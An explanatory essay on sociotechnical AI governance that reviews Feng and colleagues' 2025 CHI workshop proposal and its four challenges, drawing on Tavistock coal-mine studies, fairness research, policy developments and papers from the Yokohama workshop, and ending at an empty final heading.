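# Sociotechnical AI Governance: the 2025 research agenda of Feng and colleagues for human-computer interaction

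## Sociotechnical research and AI governance before 2025

AI governance is the set of processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. It includes laws such as the European Union's AI Act and internal company policies on the safeguards a more capable model requires. Researchers who take a sociotechnical approach study an AI system and the people, organisations and norms around it as one system. In early 2025, Feng, Pang and colleagues proposed a one-day workshop in *Sociotechnical AI Governance*, where researchers would together draft an agenda for this kind of research, and set out four challenges to guide the drafting. They looked mainly to human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computer systems and how to design those systems for them. The workshop was to be part of the field's main yearly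 conference, the CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems.

HCI originally studied one person using one machine. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Future of HCI-Policy Collaboration* that as computers spread, the field expanded to study platforms, organisations and eventually whole societies, and began to consider policy. The idea that nobody can understand a machine without considering the people who operate it came from studies of coal mining that predate HCI.

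### Coal miners and the first "socio-technical" studies

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London began studying British coal mines. Trist (1981), who helped run the project, recounts it in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. Coal was the country's chief source of power, the government had just nationalised the industry, and the mines were mechanising. Productivity did not rise as much as the new machinery should have allowed. Men were leaving for factory work, absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent, and disputes were frequent even though conditions of employment had improved.

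Before mechanisation, small groups of miners managed the whole job of getting coal themselves. The mechanised method, longwall working, put dozens of men on a long coal face and spread the job over three shifts. One crew undercut the coal by machine, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor, and another moved the conveyor forward for the following day. Each man had one task, and supervisors took over coordination, using methods Trist calls coercive.

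Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that miners in a new seam, the Haighmoor, had revived the old self-managing groups with modern equipment. Better roof control had made this possible by allowing shorter coal faces. The miners swapped roles and shifts among themselves. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high, while the rest of the pit had the industry's usual troubles.

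Haighmoor's short faces were also a technical change, so that case alone could not show what made the difference. Trist, Higgin and colleagues later came closer in *Alternative Work Organizations*, where they compared two longwall faces in the same seam, with the same cutting technology and nearly the same number of men. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single group, split one wage equally and rotated through tasks and shifts. The researchers estimated that the conventional face produced 78 per cent of its potential output and the composite face 95 per cent. Absence was 20 per cent on the conventional face, compared with 8.2 per cent on the composite face.

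The trouble on the conventional face arose because jobs and pay were divided among separate groups, while each step of the work depended on the one before. Cutters were paid by the yard, so they left some of the coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers, who were concerned with tonnage, set roof supports without much regard for the men who had to move the conveyor next. A quarter of all the time on that face went on work that one group had made for another, and nobody objected because the extra work earned extra pay. A purely technical account can't explain this, since the machines were the same on both faces. Looking only at social relations is also inadequate. At the Glacier Metal Company, where a Tavistock researcher had worked, managers adopted progressive personnel policies and changed labour relations a good deal but left the jobs themselves unchanged, and the rift between managers and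 workers stayed as wide as before.

Trist and colleagues compared only two coal faces, which is little evidence for a theory. They thought the comparison showed the direction of the effect but not its size, and they expected the better conventional faces to outproduce the weaker composite ones. They did, however, make an adjustment that worked against their own hypothesis. They allowed for the conventional face's poorer haulage, which raised its figure from 67 to 78 per cent.

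In 2024 Chen and Metcalf retold the story for policymakers in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, with the owner of a large mine as the Institute's client. There is no such owner in Trist's account, where the regional coal board stopped the Haighmoor research because it feared the shift of power that self-managing crews would bring. The National Coal Board did not dispute the later results, but it did not act on them because it was busy closing uneconomic pits and keeping the union's support. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray describe how the miners' groups kept their autonomy through new machines and new pay systems, and lost it only with full automation, which came with surveillance of the work. In both accounts, how the mines were run depended on the people with authority over them, not on the evidence about output.

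The Tavistock researchers proposed treating a workplace as a "socio-technical system", whose performance depends on how well people and equipment fit each other. Management scholars adopted the term, as did HCI researchers, who used it to explain how successful software adapts to its users' habits. Chen and Metcalf define the approach as viewing society and technology "together as one coherent system", though usage in AI policy has since become much looser.

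### The framing trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, applied the idea to machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. Computer scientists had been writing mathematical definitions of fairness and building models to satisfy them. Almost all drew the system's boundary around the model, its inputs and its outputs. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, the failure to model the entire system in which fairness has to hold.

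Their example is the risk score that courts use before trial. A program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, and a judge sees the estimate before deciding whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. The developer may guarantee that, at given thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity will stay below a certain figure. This guarantee assumes that judges follow the score. Some do, but others ignore it or depart from it in biased ways.

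Suppose a tool marks 40 of every 100 defendants as high risk in each of two racial groups, so that it treats the groups equally by its own measure. Judges then release half of the high-risk defendants in one group and a quarter in the other, and detain the rest. As a result, 20 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 30 of every 100 in the second wait for trial in jail, although the tool is as fair as before by that measure. As in the coal-face comparison, the same equipment gives different results depending on how people use it. Finding out how often such fairness guarantees fail in real courts would require observing judges.

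As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary around people as well as software, an approach the sociologist John Law called heterogeneous engineering. They concede that nobody can model every person and institution a tool touches, so they ask only that developers include at least one technical and one social element and disclose which parts they examined. For example, a developer of risk scores would have to look at how judges respond to the scores before calling the tool fair. The rule is workable, but it is weak because developers choose the social element and may pick an easy one.

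### A catalogue of technical problems

By 2024 governments and companies had made many plans for governing AI and often lacked the technical means to carry them out. For example, policymakers wanted watermarks on AI-generated content, but it was unclear whether existing watermarks could do what they hoped. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) catalogued these gaps, and Feng and colleagues wanted to complement their list. Reuel and colleagues define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work can alert officials to a problem, help them choose between policies, or give them a way to enforce one.

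The catalogue sorts problems by six capacities and four targets. The capacities are things that regulators, auditors or developers need to be able to do, and the targets are the parts of an AI system to which those capacities apply. Assessment, access, verification and security each apply to all four targets, and the table gives one problem for each of these pairings.

| Capacity | Data | Compute (chips and data centres) | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
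|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Identify problematic training data | Classify what a computing job is for | Make evaluations reliable | Evaluate effects on the world after release |
| Access | Let outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Provide researchers with computing power | Let outsiders examine models | Open up user logs and data |
| Verification | Verify what data a developer trained on | Verify where chips are | Verify claims about a model's properties | Verify that content came from an AI |
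| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Build tamper-resistant hardware | Prevent theft of models | Detect adversarial attacks |

The remaining capacities apply to all the targets. Operationalisation means turning principles and laws into technical requirements, and ecosystem monitoring means tracking how AI development and its effects change.

Assessing training data is a good example of these problems. Data can be problematic because it is private or copyrighted, or because it teaches the model falsehoods. A developer who holds the data can find social security numbers by simple pattern matching, but deciding whether a passage infringes copyright takes legal judgement. A regulator may have only the finished model and must infer from its behaviour what the training data contained. One approach is to calculate how likely it is that a particular text was in the training set. Another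 is to look for watermarks that authors placed in their work beforehand. Reuel and colleagues consider the problem open because such methods are not yet robust.

Even a perfect test would leave open questions such as who may run it, on whose complaint, and what a developer must do after failing it. Reuel and colleagues write that solving every problem in the catalogue would not solve AI governance, and they warn against technical fixes for what are often disputes about values. They describe sociotechnical research as complementary to their own. They considered making organisational processes a target in the grid but decided against it because the difficulties there are mostly non-technical. The grid therefore has no column for the procedures of a court that uses risk scores, or of a company deciding whether to release a model.

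### HCI's late arrival in policy

HCI researchers study such processes, but Yang and colleagues, most of them HCI researchers, criticised the field in 2024 for engaging with policy too late. They wrote that it too often became excited about a technology and took an interest in policy "only after things had gone off the rails". They cited the arrival of gig work with Uber, Facebook's use of AI to rank its newsfeed, and the public release of ChatGPT.

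The criticism rests more on these cases and the authors' experience than on a count of cases. They also report counterexamples. The HCI scholar Lorrie Cranor led the drafting of privacy regulations at the US Federal Trade Commission, and Colin Gray's research on deceptive web design influenced a bill in Congress. Yang and colleagues looked for published accounts of how such collaborations worked and found very few. They then gathered more than 60 papers through a workshop at CHI in 2023, nearly all by people based in democracies and most by people in the United States and Europe. Influence inside companies is even less well documented. They suspect that HCI researchers employed at Facebook shaped its content rules, but could not verify it.

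Yang and colleagues blame the way HCI judges research. Its leading venues had published many policy recommendations from participatory design workshops, in which the people a system affects help to shape it. They had published no policy proposals based on a synthesis of existing evidence, although policymakers often need these, and young researchers have little career incentive to write them. Lack of interest does not seem to be the explanation, since the number of publications in the field that mention policy had risen by more than 40 per cent since 2021.

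The authors propose four remedies. HCI should state explicitly where its methods clash with those of policy, and its reviewers and textbooks should recognise work that bridges the two. The field should also encourage many combinations of technical, human and policy expertise, and coordinate them so that it has something ready when a chance to change the law suddenly arises.

The methods of HCI and policymaking clash most visibly over evidence. An HCI study usually follows particular people using a particular system, whereas a law covers millions of people and many products, so policymakers ask for evidence on a scale that HCI rarely produces. For a very new technology, such evidence may not exist. As a modest first step, Yang and colleagues suggest that researchers could say whether a harm they observed is specific to one product or population, and whether the fault lies in the text of a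 law or in its enforcement.

Yang and colleagues also want the field to recognise some more adventurous work. The computer scientist Reuben Kirkham brings legal cases partly to study how the law works in practice, and has changed the law several times. Another group proposed iCAPS, a simulated city in which designers can change the behaviour of self-driving cars, the layout of streets and the rules of the road together and see what happens. Of all the examples, iCAPS responds most directly to the complaint about lateness, because it lets people try out a policy before the technology is on the street. HCI researchers would have to trust a simulation where they would normally test a design with real people, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the field would accept that. They disagreed about whether their whole proposal was too radical or too obvious.

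### Calls without a research programme

By late 2024 there were many calls for a sociotechnical approach to AI governance, several of which Chen and Metcalf list. The US standards agency NIST described AI systems as "inherently socio-technical" in January 2023. Later that year, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. A year after NIST's statement, the British government spoke of building "sociotechnical infrastructure" when it introduced its AI Safety Institute. Data & Society's *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* argued that governments should bring the humanities and social sciences into hiring and procurement because technical assessments alone are insufficient.

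An official could learn from these documents whom to hire, but a researcher looking for a question to work on would have found much less in them. Reuel and colleagues had sorted their problems by the reader's training so that a cryptographer or a hardware engineer could quickly find the relevant ones, but the seven backgrounds they list are all technical. Feng and colleagues write in the body of their paper that concrete agendas for applying sociotechnical methods to governance "have yet to emerge", while their abstract says that research directions are "only beginning to emerge". The abstract's wording is more accurate. Sarah Dean and others had set out axes for sociotechnical research on AI in 2021, on which Feng and colleagues drew, and by 2023 there was also published work on classifying sociotechnical harms and on evaluating the safety of generative AI in its social setting. HCI researchers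 still lacked a list of open governance questions comparable to the one that engineers had.

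## The 2025 paper and its four challenges

Feng and colleagues' paper is a six-page proposal for a workshop where other people would help write that list. It appeared in the Extended Abstracts of the CHI 2025 conference. Four of the nine authors were at the University of Washington. The others were at Carnegie Mellon, Brown, Cornell Tech, Microsoft Research and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington, D.C.

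In *Workshops*, their call for proposals, the organisers of CHI 2025 prescribed the sections of a proposal, from a motivation to a plan for accessibility, and allowed up to eight pages. Feng and colleagues therefore devote most of their six pages to biographies, a timetable and arrangements for remote attendance, and little more than one page to the argument and the four challenges. A jury helped the organisers choose among the proposals, of which they had accepted between 25 and 47 per cent in earlier years.

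### The argument for an HCI agenda

Feng and colleagues argue that governments and companies are doing more to govern AI, but that technical work alone is not enough because the people and organisations around a system also shape its effects. Researchers have already written agendas for the technical side, including the catalogue by Reuel and colleagues. Feng and colleagues argue that HCI can fill the gap because its researchers have long studied people and technology together.

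The support for these claims is uneven. Feng and colleagues give examples of growing governance, and the technical agendas plainly exist. For the claim that technical work is "by no means sufficient on its own", they cite other work instead of giving reasons. The cited works do contain reasons. Selbst and colleagues, for example, argue that a risk score can be fair while the court using it is not. But much of that literature is about building technology. On governing it, Feng and colleagues cite four publications, including one by Chen and Metcalf and another co-written by Amy Winecoff, who also co-wrote the proposal.

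The claim about HCI is the least supported. Feng and colleagues "believe" that the CHI community is "uniquely positioned" to do this research, given its history and range of expertise, but they describe no case in which HCI research changed a governance decision. Researchers in other fields could make much the same claim, and Data & Society had already made a similar case for the humanities and social sciences.

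Good methods may not be enough. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, use two case studies to argue that sociotechnical research enters AI governance through relationships, and that "translating" findings into policy language is not enough. The workshop plan partly addressed this, since its first aim was to connect HCI researchers with people in law and policy. The agenda also does not need the word "uniquely", because it only needs some questions that HCI's methods can help to answer.

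### What became of the policy examples

The examples of growing governance date from 2023 and 2024, and the two American ones have changed a great deal since. Feng and colleagues write that major AI labs "voluntarily committed" to President Biden's executive order on AI, but this conflates two events. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. The executive order, which Biden signed on 30 October that year, instructed federal agencies and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, so it was not a voluntary commitment. The early warning evaluations that Feng and colleagues mention come from Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework.

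President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, after CHI 2025's 9 January deadline for final versions of workshop proposals, so the example was out of date by the time of the workshop. Federal policy has since returned to voluntary promises. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that in September 2026 Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

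Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and, as Firstpost reported, removed that requirement. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds nonbinding public safety goals and regular risk reports.

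Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including slow government action and safeguards too demanding for one company to achieve alone. Another was the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governance based on careful evaluation faces the same timing problem.

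Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has continued to change, and its changelog runs to version 3.4, of 8 July. In an April 2026 entry in its version history, Anthropic (2026) states that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The company used that freedom on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay in training. Both stories drew on *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside AI companies.

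The two foreign laws have held up better as examples. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect in January 2026. Governance has therefore grown in some places and become more voluntary in others. Its leadership in the United States has changed within two years, which makes the agenda's question of who leads governance harder to settle.

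### The four challenges and an invented case

Feng and colleagues identify four challenges: anticipating risks, identifying where to act and who should lead, designing interventions, and evaluating those interventions. They list two questions under each challenge but give no worked example. In a hypothetical case, a city runs a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits, and 2 per cent of its answers are wrong.

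| Who asks | Questions a month | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native speakers | 5,000 | 550 | 11% |
| Everyone else | 45,000 | 450 | 1% |
| All users | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |

**Anticipating.** Feng and colleagues ask how sociotechnical methods can identify the critical risks of an AI system, and what practical guidelines would help people foresee and rank them. For the city, an answer would be a ranked list of likely harms, drawn up before launch by a procedure that another city could repeat. The average error rate of 2 per cent would be a poor guide because it does not show that non-native speakers, who ask a tenth of the questions, receive 55 per cent of the wrong answers. It also does not show how serious each error is. A wrong opening time costs someone a bus fare, while a wrong answer about eligibility may cost months of income.

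HCI researchers could interview applicants and watch caseworkers to learn which mistakes do the most damage. They could also run a scenario workshop like the one in *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), where experts played members of a US Defense Department advisory committee and followed one hypothetical AI capability through three sessions, on benefits, misuse, and safeguards.

 The method depends on who is in the room, and a session without non-native speakers could easily miss the chatbot's largest problem.

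The **identifying** challenge covers where to focus and who should take part or lead, but its listed questions are only about people: which stakeholders should lead in which contexts, how to ensure diverse representation, and what role HCI researchers should play. In the chatbot's case, the city has to know where the errors arise before it can say who should lead. The vendor has to fix the model if it misreads unusual grammar, but the benefits office has to rewrite the official guidance if the chatbot is repeating its legal language. A useful answer would list the decisions that affect the errors, who can make each one, and who bears the consequences.

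Interviews and co-design workshops, in which researchers and practitioners work on a problem together, could supply much of this. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) describes five such workshops with 15 practitioners. Each participant first sorted a set of problems by when they were most likely to arise in using a machine-learning tool, and the groups then discussed their disagreements. Caseworkers could sort the chatbot's errors in the same way. That would show the city where to step in, but workshops can't settle who should have the authority to do so, because that is partly a political question.

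The **designing** challenge is to work out which processes and interactive tools could support governance and how to make them feasible. Suppose the city passes every question from a non-native speaker to a caseworker. At six minutes each, 5,000 questions a month would take 500 hours, or about three full-time staff. The city would also have to find out who is a non-native speaker, and some applicants may not want to tell a government office. A cheaper design might offer everyone the option of a human in several languages and pass on only questions about eligibility and deadlines.

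Answering this challenge would require a working prototype and evidence that staff and applicants can use it on an ordinary day. HCI is best equipped for this challenge because its researchers routinely build prototypes and test them with users, and Feng, Kuo and Zhang all build tools that let more people take part in governance. But making an intervention feasible can limit what it changes. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a startup's AI governance officer fitted a workshop into a strategy meeting that the company had already scheduled. Colleagues came to see governance as a shared concern, but they gained no extra time for it, and the officer kept final responsibility for compliance.

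**Evaluating.** Feng and colleagues ask how to judge the success of governance in the short and long term, and in the right context. A sensible measure, such as the chatbot's error rate, can mislead. Suppose the city changes nothing, but non-native speakers ask half as many questions because some have given up on the chatbot. It now answers 47,500 questions and gets 725 wrong, so its error rate falls from 2 to about 1.5 per cent even though no answer has improved.

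To avoid this, the city would need error rates for each group, counts of people who have stopped asking, and a comparison, perhaps by introducing a new design in some districts first. Researchers could combine the chatbot's logs with interviews of people who left. Over a longer period, the better measure is whether people receive the benefits they are entitled to, but that takes months to observe and depends on many things besides the chatbot.

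### The source of the four challenges

Feng and colleagues say they adapted the challenges to governance from *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), but they do not say which axis became which challenge. Dean and colleagues instead aimed to compare how three research fields understand the relation between their systems and society. The fields were AI safety, fair machine learning, and "human-in-the-loop autonomy", which covers robots and other physical systems that operate around people.

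They use consumer drones to illustrate the comparison. Researchers in human-in-the-loop autonomy would try to guarantee that a drone does not hit anyone, and would look to official certification to decide which guarantees it needs. AI safety researchers would forecast what swarms of more capable drones might do. Fair machine learning researchers would look for bias in the software that recognises people, and might reject some uses altogether, such as surveillance. The four axes describe these differences, and the table compares the axes with the challenges.

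| Axis | What it asks about a research field | Nearest challenge | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | What does the field consider worthwhile, and how does it measure that? | Anticipating risks | Loose: ranking risks requires a view of what matters |
| Optimization | How does the system as modelled relate to the world around it? | Identifying where to act | Loose: both involve deciding what to include |
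| Consensus | How do people reach agreement on risk, and who takes part? | Identifying who should lead | Close |
| Failure | Is failure inevitable, and how do people contain and measure it? | Designing and evaluating | Partial: containing failure is design, measuring it is evaluation |

Consensus is the only axis that is nearly unchanged in the challenges, though it includes forecasting risks, which Feng and colleagues would place under anticipating. The challenges follow the order of a policy process, from finding a problem to checking the remedy, whereas the axes have no order. This makes them closer to the uses that Reuel and colleagues list for technical work, which also begin with spotting a problem and end with enforcement. The main addition is the question of who should lead. The resemblance to Reuel and colleagues' list may be a coincidence, since most accounts of policymaking have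 similar stages.

Dean and colleagues' value axis concerns which direction of progress a field promotes, and they discuss refusing a technology as a serious option. That idea is harder to see in Feng and colleagues' adaptation, where the eight questions mostly take the AI system as given. A city could answer all eight without asking whether benefit applicants want a chatbot at all. Withdrawing the chatbot would count as an intervention, but none of the questions suggests it.

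### What the proposal leaves open

Feng and colleagues do not rank the four challenges, so a funder with money for only one would not know where to start. They also do not define success or report any results. But they were writing a call for contributions, which is meant to be open. CHI 2025 made participants responsible for a workshop's content and discussion, and warned organisers against miniature paper sessions. Feng and colleagues planned for attendees to write the research questions at round tables and collect them in a public repository.

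This answers the complaints about ranking and results well, but it is weaker on success because contributors need a common standard for others to compare their work. One team might judge the city's chatbot by its correct answers and another by the benefits that applicants eventually receive. If both reported success, the city would still not know which design to adopt.

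## The Yokohama workshop of April 2025

Feng and colleagues left both the research questions and the definition of "sociotechnical AI governance" to the workshop's participants. Their timetable for 27 April 2025 began with a 45-minute panel on the definition. The panellists were to come from inside and outside HCI so that they could also point out where the field's methods overlapped with existing governance work.

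Participants with accepted papers, which could be up to four pages long, would then present posters, half in the morning and half in the afternoon. The organisers encouraged each presenter to bring a question. Straight after each poster session, the presenters would lead roundtables on whichever of the four challenges their work addressed. Each table would have 45 minutes to find open research questions and ways to tackle them, and would write its results on a shared online canvas. The afternoon tables would add to the morning's canvases, and everyone would have half an hour at the end to read and comment on them all.

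This was a sensible way to get from papers to questions, because each discussion started from work that somebody at the table had done, but it left little time for the questions. The organisers expected about 30 people in the room and 15 online. If the 30 spread evenly over four tables, each table would have seven or eight people sharing 45 minutes, or about six minutes each. Presenters also chose their own tables, so a less popular challenge might have had hardly anyone to work on it.

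Most of what is known about the day comes from Feng's (2025) posts on Bluesky. He and Pang opened the panel, and he described the morning poster session as "a full house" but gave no attendance figure. Microsoft, which employed one of the organisers, listed the workshop in room G416 with sessions until 17:50 (Microsoft, 2025). That was almost an hour later than planned, so the timetable probably changed.

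### The keynote speaker's case for system safety

The keynote speaker was Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, and the organisers announced the title of his talk as "Algorithmic Harm and Safety Are Sociotechnical, But Are Our Interventions?" Dobbe had addressed much the same question two months earlier in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had written ahead of a summit in Paris.

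Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. Its main principle is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the operators and their work instructions, and never of one component. In the abstract for the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*, he wrote, "A knife cannot be safe, neither can an AI model". The International AI Safety Report defined a system as one or more models plus other software, such as filters and interfaces. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out the user, and therefore remedies such as training requirements, protocols and bans.

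He also separates safety from reliability, since better accuracy is neither sufficient for safety nor always necessary for it. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes.

On this view, most current interventions are not sociotechnical. Developers add filters or further training to a finished model. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI assigned technical and non-technical measures to different working groups. Dobbe would start with what safety requires in a particular setting and derive the requirements for the model from that. He had already argued for measures across technical, social and institutional components in a handbook chapter, *System Safety and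 Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

The argument works well for an airline or a benefits office, where somebody can describe the setting, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot list all its uses. Dobbe accepts this, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and recommends simpler systems for many safety-critical jobs. That is reasonable advice for a hospital choosing software, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do about a model that millions of people already use. The knife comparison also goes too far, because some changes to the model alone do reduce harm. In almost any setting, a model that refuses to help someone make a biological weapon is less dangerous than one that agrees.

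### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Herrmann's workshop paper, *Keeping the organization in the loop* (2025), proposes an intervention of the kind Dobbe wants. Many plans for governing AI rely on a "human in the loop", a person who can check and overrule the system. Herrmann argues that this fails unless the person's employer allows time for checking, trains people to do it and supports those who disagree with the system's output. He developed the idea with Sabine Pfeiffer from research on predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when equipment will need repair.

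Herrmann describes seven "reciprocal influences" between managers' decisions and everyday work. The table applies them to the hypothetical benefits chatbot, in a version where caseworkers check its answers.

| What oversight depends on | What managers have to do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for intervening | Settle who may intervene and when | Caseworkers may withdraw a wrong answer |
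| Staff | Train, encourage and protect people who question the AI | Nobody loses pay for working more slowly |
| People outside the unit | Tell those whom an intervention affects | The telephone helpline hears about the withdrawal |
| Changing circumstances | Follow new laws, markets and technology | A new benefit rule prompts a check of old answers |
| Quality control | Review the interventions as well as the AI | A supervisor samples the caseworkers' corrections |
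| Development of the AI | Turn repeated corrections into changes to the system | The vendor fixes an answer that staff correct every week |
| The original task | Arrange the work so that people can judge the output | Caseworkers decide on an answer before reading the chatbot's |

The list is useful because a city could check itself against each row. It also shows how much time oversight takes. Caseworkers who decide on an answer before seeing the chatbot's are less likely to defer to it, but they lose much of the time it was supposed to save. Staff at the startup in *Engaged AI Governance* got no extra time for governance.

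Herrmann does not test whether organisations that follow all seven catch more errors. He also raises, but does not solve, the problem that employees may not want to oversee an AI system at all. He asks which kinds of feedback and recognition would motivate them, and warns that human intervention can make results worse where the AI performs better alone. Shared pay gave the miners on the composite coal face a reason to look after the next shift. Herrmann lets staff negotiate the rules but gives most of the coordinating to managers, and it is unclear what staff would gain.

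### Risks that no single system shows

Herrmann's proposal covers only the organisation and its immediate partners. In *Risk Society and AI*, Følstad and Brandtzaeg discuss harm that comes from many organisations using AI at once. Researchers and regulators usually assess the trustworthiness of AI one system at a time. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage that system's risks.

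Testing AI tools separately can miss the effect of shared errors. Suppose ten employers each use a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good applicants. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten trillion. If all ten are built on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is one in twenty. An auditor who tested each tool separately would find the same 5 per cent error rate in both cases.

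Følstad and Brandtzaeg base their argument on the work of the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who proposed in the 1980s that modern societies increasingly organise themselves around the risks their own technology produces. Beck wrote about nuclear energy, pollution and genetic engineering, whose risks cross borders, are hard to predict and often have no clear culprit. The public may fear such risks too much or too little. Følstad and Brandtzaeg find the same features in AI. They conclude that researchers should assess trustworthiness for society as a whole, and do so in an open "research commons" where they share questions, data and analyses with the public.

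AI only partly resembles Beck's cases. As Følstad and Brandtzaeg acknowledge, a few large companies lead AI development, so for some harms there is an obvious party to hold responsible. They don't say how to measure trustworthiness across a society, which is the difficult part. Their hope that open research will increase public trust is untested, and if the research uncovers serious risks, trust ought to fall. The stronger reason for openness is that outsiders may notice harms that experts overlook. *Accountability of Generative AI* (Nakao, 2025), another paper for the workshop, reaches a similar position for a different reason. Because even experts cannot trace how generative models produce their output, Nakao likens the models to a force of nature and wants citizens to help judge the risks.

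### A word both "ubiquitous and hollow"

These authors all call their work sociotechnical, but they use the word variously for an engineered system, a workplace or a whole society. In 2024 Chen and Metcalf suggested that the word "may be among the most misunderstood in AI policy". At the Yokohama workshop, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) made a stronger version of this complaint in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*. Dobbe was one of the paper's eight authors.

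On 15 October 2024 they searched three academic databases for work that mentioned both AI and "sociotechnical", and found 1,525 articles. When they wrote the paper, they were still screening these at a rate of 100 every two weeks, which would take about seven months for the whole set. They distinguish three uses of the word, based on what they had read by then.

In the instrumental use, people borrow sociotechnical language to make a technical product look legitimate or compliant, as with a checklist that adds social questions at the end of development, or a company's ethics principles with no means of carrying them out. In the implementation-oriented use, researchers try to change how people build and deploy AI, for instance through participatory design or better documentation. In the critical use, they examine whose interests a system serves, what labour and resources it consumes, and what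 environmental damage it causes. Mehrotra and colleagues see a weakness in each of these two more serious uses. Implementers struggle to turn theory into methods that fit both a standard and a local setting, and critics may never propose a workable alternative.

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the term "sociotechnical" has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". The number of articles supports "ubiquitous", at least among academics, but there is much less evidence for "hollow". They do not report how many articles fall into each category. They also exclude articles that use "sociotechnical" merely as an adjective, which are the best evidence of hollow use, and anything without peer review, such as the corporate principles they criticise. They call the findings preliminary, and the charge of hollowness is best read as an informed impression.

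The categories can also be hard to apply. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a checklist for clinical AI as instrumental but model cards (short standard documents on a model's uses and limits) as implementation-oriented. A company could fill in either one carefully or just for show. The difference between the two uses often lies in what people do with a tool, which reviewers cannot observe by reading published articles.

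The 2025 proposal is implementation-oriented in its aims. Feng and colleagues ask for tools and processes that people can use in practice, and Mehrotra and colleagues cite work by three of the organisers, Suresh, Tseng and Reinecke, as examples of this approach. The proposal's wording supports this classification less well. "Sociotechnical" occurs in three of its eight questions, and deleting it from all three would not change what a researcher would do. One question asks how to identify risks "with sociotechnical methods" but names no method. This wording is close to instrumental use, but the workshop opened with a panel on the term's meaning, which suggests that Feng and colleagues wanted more than the label.

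The proposal contains little of the critical use. The call for papers mentions "power dynamics", but none of the eight questions does. The four challenges come from Dean and colleagues' axes, which Mehrotra and colleagues cite as critical work. Feng and colleagues therefore turned a critical framework into a practical one when they adapted the axes, which helps to explain why they dropped the option of refusing a technology.

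Older research gives "sociotechnical" a more definite meaning. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, points out that a prominent agenda for human-centred AI praises the sociotechnical perspective without citing any of its basic principles. He and others had earlier condensed those principles into eight rules of thumb and checked them against 306 problems from 13 cases in fields such as health care and manufacturing. One rule is that people should be able to vary how they do a task, which for AI includes deciding whether to use its output. An evaluator could visit an office to check this. Only one of the 13 cases involved AI, so Herrmann revised the rules using published guidelines. The revised rules still need testing in workplaces.

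The complaint by Mehrotra and colleagues came up again in February 2026, at a session in New Delhi with nearly the same title as their paper. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an account by ICAI, a Dutch consortium of AI labs, repeats sentences about fragmented meanings from the paper's abstract. It also calls the session a "flagship demonstration" of Dutch commitment to AI governance that positioned ICAI as a "thought leader". Using a sociotechnical event to promote an institution is very close to what Mehrotra and colleagues mean by "instrumental".

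### After the workshop

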